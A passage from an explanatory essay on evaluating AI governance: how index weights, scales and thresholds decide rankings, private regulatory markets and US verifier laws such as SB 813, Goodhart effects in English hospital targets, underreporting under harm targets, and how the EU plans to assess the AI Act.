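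In the pilot, OpenAI had a known-only score of 0.32 with about 40 percent coverage, and Anthropic had 0.20 with about 28 percent. If coverage was the same in every pillar, OpenAI's true score could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's anywhere from 0.06 to 0.78. The pilot therefore can't establish which company gives people more say, and a single score for each would not have shown this.

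Mushkani admits that a company could game AIPI by publishing documents that don't match what it does. He requires dated evidence and gives credit for outside audits, which should help. He also doesn't penalise companies for disclosing incidents and gives them credit if they explain what went wrong.

### How weights and scales choose the winner

An index of AI governance that combines safety, equity, trust and resilience would need a weight for each. Suppose two countries' regulatory systems receive these scores, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

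| | Safety | Equity | Trust | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Regime B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, B wins by 0.65 to 0.60. If safety has a weight of 0.55 and the others 0.15 each, A wins by 0.72 to 0.63. They tie when safety has a weight of about 0.36 and the other three share the rest equally. If someone drew the four weights at random, with every possible set equally likely, A would win about 35 percent of the time.

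The scale matters as much as the weights. Suppose the safety score is 1 minus the harm rate divided by the worst rate on the scale. If the worst rate is 10 harms per million uses, A scores 0.9 with 1 harm per million and B scores 0.6 with 4. If the designers raise the worst rate to 40, A scores 0.975 and B scores 0.9. The gap in safety shrinks from 0.3 to 0.075, although neither country's harm rate has changed, and B now has the higher overall score even when safety has a weight of 0.55.

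| Method | Regime A | Regime B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.65 | B |
| Weight of 0.55 on safety | 0.72 | 0.63 | A |
| The same weights, with the longer safety scale | 0.76 | 0.80 | B |
| Minimum of 0.5 on every measure | Fails on equity | Passes | B |
| Minimum of 0.7 on safety | Passes | Fails | A |

A weighted average also lets a high score in one area make up for a low score in any other. B could lose another 0.1 on safety and keep the same total by gaining 0.1 on trust, perhaps through advertising. Minimum thresholds prevent this, and Mushkani recommends that organisations using AIPI to choose a supplier set separate ones for the total, each pillar and coverage. But someone still has to choose the thresholds, and a tiny difference can decide who passes.

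A dashboard shows the four measures side by side without adding them up. Readers can see that A is safer and B is fairer, and a minister can't hide a rise in injuries behind a rise in trust. But a dashboard doesn't settle which regime is better, so readers apply their own weights, often without noticing.

A dashboard with a minimum for safety seems best for most public purposes. A government that needs a ranking can also publish the total, along with the weight at which the ranking would change.

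### Private regulators and public targets

A target goes further than a score, because someone gains by meeting it or loses by missing it. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose a system of regulation built around targets for outcomes, an idea they first proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, a company that such a system would regulate.

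A proposal to license private AI regulators is meant to solve two problems. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI quickly, but leaving the rules to industry lets private companies make decisions that belong to voters. Under the proposal, the government decides what regulation must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. It licenses several private regulators, and every car company must hire one. A private regulator might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to detect risky driving. Car companies can choose the cheapest or most efficient regulator and switch when they like. The government measures the results, and a regulator that misses the target can lose its licence.

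Companies could choose whichever regulator is most lenient. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and cite two failures. Credit rating agencies failed before the 2008 financial crisis, when they were shielded from liability and had no formal government oversight. The US aviation regulator's oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded before two crashes of the 737 MAX. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments must check regulators' results and be willing to withdraw their licences. This may be easier with five or ten regulators to watch instead of a thousand companies. They also accept that a regulatory market can't work if only two or three companies make a given kind of AI.

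Chance also makes a regulator's record hard to judge. Suppose the government allows 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, and each regulator's clients drive 20 million miles a year, so the limit is 14 crashes. A good regulator whose clients have a true rate of 0.6 would exceed the limit in about 23 percent of years. A bad one whose clients have a true rate of 0.8 would pass in about 37 percent. With 200 million miles each, these errors would fall to about 3 and 6 percent. Dividing the cars among more regulators improves competition but makes each one's record less reliable. Regulators would also have a reason to avoid clients in cities such as San Francisco, where crashes are more common.

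For catastrophes, there may be no record at all. In Hadfield and Clark's example, the goal is to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons, and a panel of experts would license testing companies that could provide "high confidence" that a model doesn't help them do so. This is sensible because nobody should wait for attacks to happen in order to count them. But the panel would be judging the quality of tests, so an outcome target for a very rare harm becomes a standard for procedures.

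### What American lawmakers have adopted

Several American bills use a similar idea under the name "independent verification organisations". California's SB 813 is the most developed, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks its versions. In an early draft, if a certified AI system injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a later draft, in which verifiers would have judged whether systems achieved "demonstrable outcomes" for safety.

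The law the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither provision. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must write the criteria for choosing verifiers by January 2028. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. Verifiers propose their own metrics and methods, and report each year on their methods and any changes in their funding, but they don't have to report harm. The law does forbid making a verifier's pay depend on its findings, which removes one reason to be lenient.

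Other states have done less or chosen a different approach. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes verification bodies and sponsored SB 813, describes the law in Virginia and a bill in Connecticut.

| Measure | Status in 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Signed in September | Sets up a voluntary system of approved verifiers |
| Virginia, SB 384 and HB 797 | Signed in April | Orders a study of such a system |
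| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Passed by the legislature | Creates a voluntary pilot |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed in July | Requires annual audits of the largest developers from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft released in June | Would license verifiers and require checks twice a year |

The Illinois law is the strongest of the four state measures because its audits are compulsory. But its auditors assess procedures, checking whether a developer has complied with the law and followed its own published safety framework. None of the four measures makes a verifier's licence depend on how much harm its clients cause, so evidence on whether outcome targets work has to come from other fields.

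### What targets did in English hospitals

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. One of the best-studied examples is the English health service, where from 2001 to 2005 the government gave every hospital and ambulance service an annual rating of zero to three stars, largely for meeting targets such as maximum waiting times. Managers could lose their jobs if their organisations were rated poorly.

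*What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, examined the results. The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to about 5 percent in mid-2004. But inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their records to show that crews had reached urgent calls within the eight-minute target. One hospital met its target for first eye appointments by delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 of its patients lost their vision over two years.

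The targets still seem to have helped. Carol Propper and colleagues (2010) compared England with Scotland, which had not adopted the same system, and found that the targets reduced waits for planned treatment. They found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care overall. A target can therefore improve what it measures even if some people cheat, particularly when almost everyone agrees on the goal and outsiders can check the records.

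Hadfield and Clark describe the numerical targets China already has for chatbots. In tests, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. Pairing the two targets is clever, since a model that refused everything would pass the first and fail the second. But developers compile the test questions themselves, so they could choose easy ones.

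### How a harm target can reward silence

A target for reported harm is especially easy to meet dishonestly, because the number depends on two things:

reported harm = actual harm × share reported

Suppose two companies each cause 100 injuries a year and report half of them. A regulator rewards any company that cuts its reported injuries by 40 percent.

| | Actual injuries, year 2 | Share reported, year 2 | Reported injuries, year 1 | Reported injuries, year 2 |
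|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company P | 70 | 80% | 50 | 56 |
| Company Q | 100 | 30% | 50 | 30 |

P has prevented 30 injuries and become more open, but its reported figure rises by 12 percent, so the reward goes to Q, which has prevented none. Q can win without falsifying anything, since a complaints page that is hard to find might be enough.

A second source can expose this. Suppose hospitals independently record 40 of Q's injuries in the first year, and 20 of those also appear among the 50 that Q reported. Biologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of animal populations:

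estimated total = (first count × second count) / number in both

This gives 50 × 40 / 20 = 100 injuries. In the second year, Q reports 30, hospitals again record 40, and 12 appear on both lists, so the estimate is still 100. The regulator can see that reporting fell but harm didn't. The method assumes that hospitals are equally likely to record an injury whether or not the company reported it. If serious injuries are more likely to appear on both lists, the estimate will be too low.

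The method requires that someone outside the company can see the injuries and match them to the company's reports, so it would suit driverless cars much better than harmful conversations with chatbots. Where no outside source exists, a regulator should probably reward companies for prompt and complete reports and leave the number of injuries out of the reward.

### How the European Union plans to judge the AI Act

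The European Commission published an impact assessment, SWD(2021) 84, with its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. A financial statement attached to the proposal listed indicators for judging the law. One was the number of serious incidents and breaches of fundamental rights, broken down by field of use. The Commission planned to express it as a total, as a share of AI applications in use and as a share of the citizens concerned. Other indicators covered investment in AI and the share of companies using it.

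The incident indicator is close to a proper outcome measure because it includes exposure. But it has no severity weights, so a death would count the same as a wrongly refused benefit. It also depends on companies' reports, and there are few of these because the duty to report serious incidents probably applies to almost no one yet.

Article 112 of the Act requires regular reviews. The first, the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026), considered only whether to change the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. The Commission consulted member states, received 547 responses from companies, organisations and individuals, and reviewed 3,791 incidents from the OECD's monitor, dated from January 2024 to May 2025.

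The Commission used the incidents to find gaps in the law. Almost half were outside the Act or already covered by other EU laws, and about 10 percent were likely to come under the Act's rules for regulated products. About 30 percent deserved a closer look, two-thirds of them for possible prohibited practices and one-third for possible high-risk uses. The clearest gap was that the Act's prohibitions didn't cover AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent. The Commission also decided to monitor chatbots that offer emotional support, most of which don't belong to any high-risk category.

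News reports are good enough for finding such gaps, but they can't be used to tell whether the Act reduced harm. The incidents came from all over the world, and the summaries were often too brief to classify, so the Commission described shares as "substantial" or "small" instead of giving percentages. Most of the Act's rules didn't apply yet, and member states said they had too little experience to judge the ones that did.

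The first full evaluation is due by August 2029. Because the European Union postponed the main high-risk rules, by then the Commission will have 20 months of experience with the rules for listed uses and only 12 months with the rules for regulated products.

### What attribution requires

Attribution means showing that a policy caused a change in a measure. Harm may fall after a law because of the law, or because models improved, people learned to use them or journalists lost interest. The usual way to separate these is to compare the change in a place with the law to the change in a similar place without it:

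effect of the law = change with the law − change without it

Suppose harmful errors in hiring software fall from 10 to 7 per million decisions in a country that regulates it, and from 10 to 8 in a neighbouring country that doesn't. If the two countries would have followed the same trend without the law, the law's effect is (−3) − (−2) = −1 error per million decisions, and two-thirds of the fall would have happened anyway.

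It also requires a baseline, meaning data from before the law took effect. A law that makes companies report harm can make later data impossible to compare with that baseline. If actual incidents fall from 100 to 50 while the share reported rises from 20 to 60 percent, reported incidents rise from 20 to 30, and a law that halved incidents appears to have increased them. Governments therefore need to start collecting data before the rules begin. The European Union's postponement helps here, because it gives the Commission until December 2027 to record how much harm high-risk systems cause without the rules.

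*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes the data this would take. Governments would link information on which industries and regions use AI, what people use it for, and what harm follows. AI companies already hold much of the information on use, but they rarely publish it because competitors could learn from it. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by requesting a few figures, such as the amount of use by region and by industry. Combined with counts of harm, those two figures would be enough to calculate separate harm rates for regulated and unregulated places.

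A fair comparison group is harder to find for AI than for hospitals. If a company changes its product worldwide to comply with European law, harm decreases by the same amount in Europe and elsewhere, so the formula gives an effect of zero even though the law worked. Companies may also change their products years before the rules apply, which lowers the baseline level of harm and makes the law seem less effective than it was.

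Finally, evaluators have to keep the same definition of what they are counting. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from its previous index but added two on harm and recruited a new expert, so part of OpenAI's drop from C+ to C may come from these changes. This is harder with AI systems because the product itself keeps changing. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, imagines a hospital program that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak, its developer retrains it every night for a month and adds new fairness constraints, then insists that it is still the same system. Many of the doctors disagree and want a full reassessment.

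Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same system only if its function, the standards it must meet and how well it meets them do not change. This may be a good test for deciding when to inspect a system again, but it would be a poor one for evaluating a law. A system that became safer would count as a new system, so the comparison would not include its improvement. Evaluators would do better to track everything that performs a given function, such as sorting emergency patients, even if its safety changes.

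No study seems to have estimated the causal effect of an AI rule on harm. Kesari's research on laws that require companies to report data breaches is close in method, since it compared American states over time, but those laws aren't specific to AI. At least one study has estimated the causal effect of an AI rule, but on programmers' output rather than harm. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to get around the block rose.

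They could isolate the effect because the block was sudden, covered one country and affected something that GitHub records by the hour. AI rules with long notice periods, applied to harms that nobody counts, offer none of these advantages. American states may provide the next opportunity, because their rules on hiring software start on different dates. Connecticut employers don't have to notify applicants until October 2027, so researchers still have time to collect data on who gets interviews there and in a neighbouring state without such a rule.
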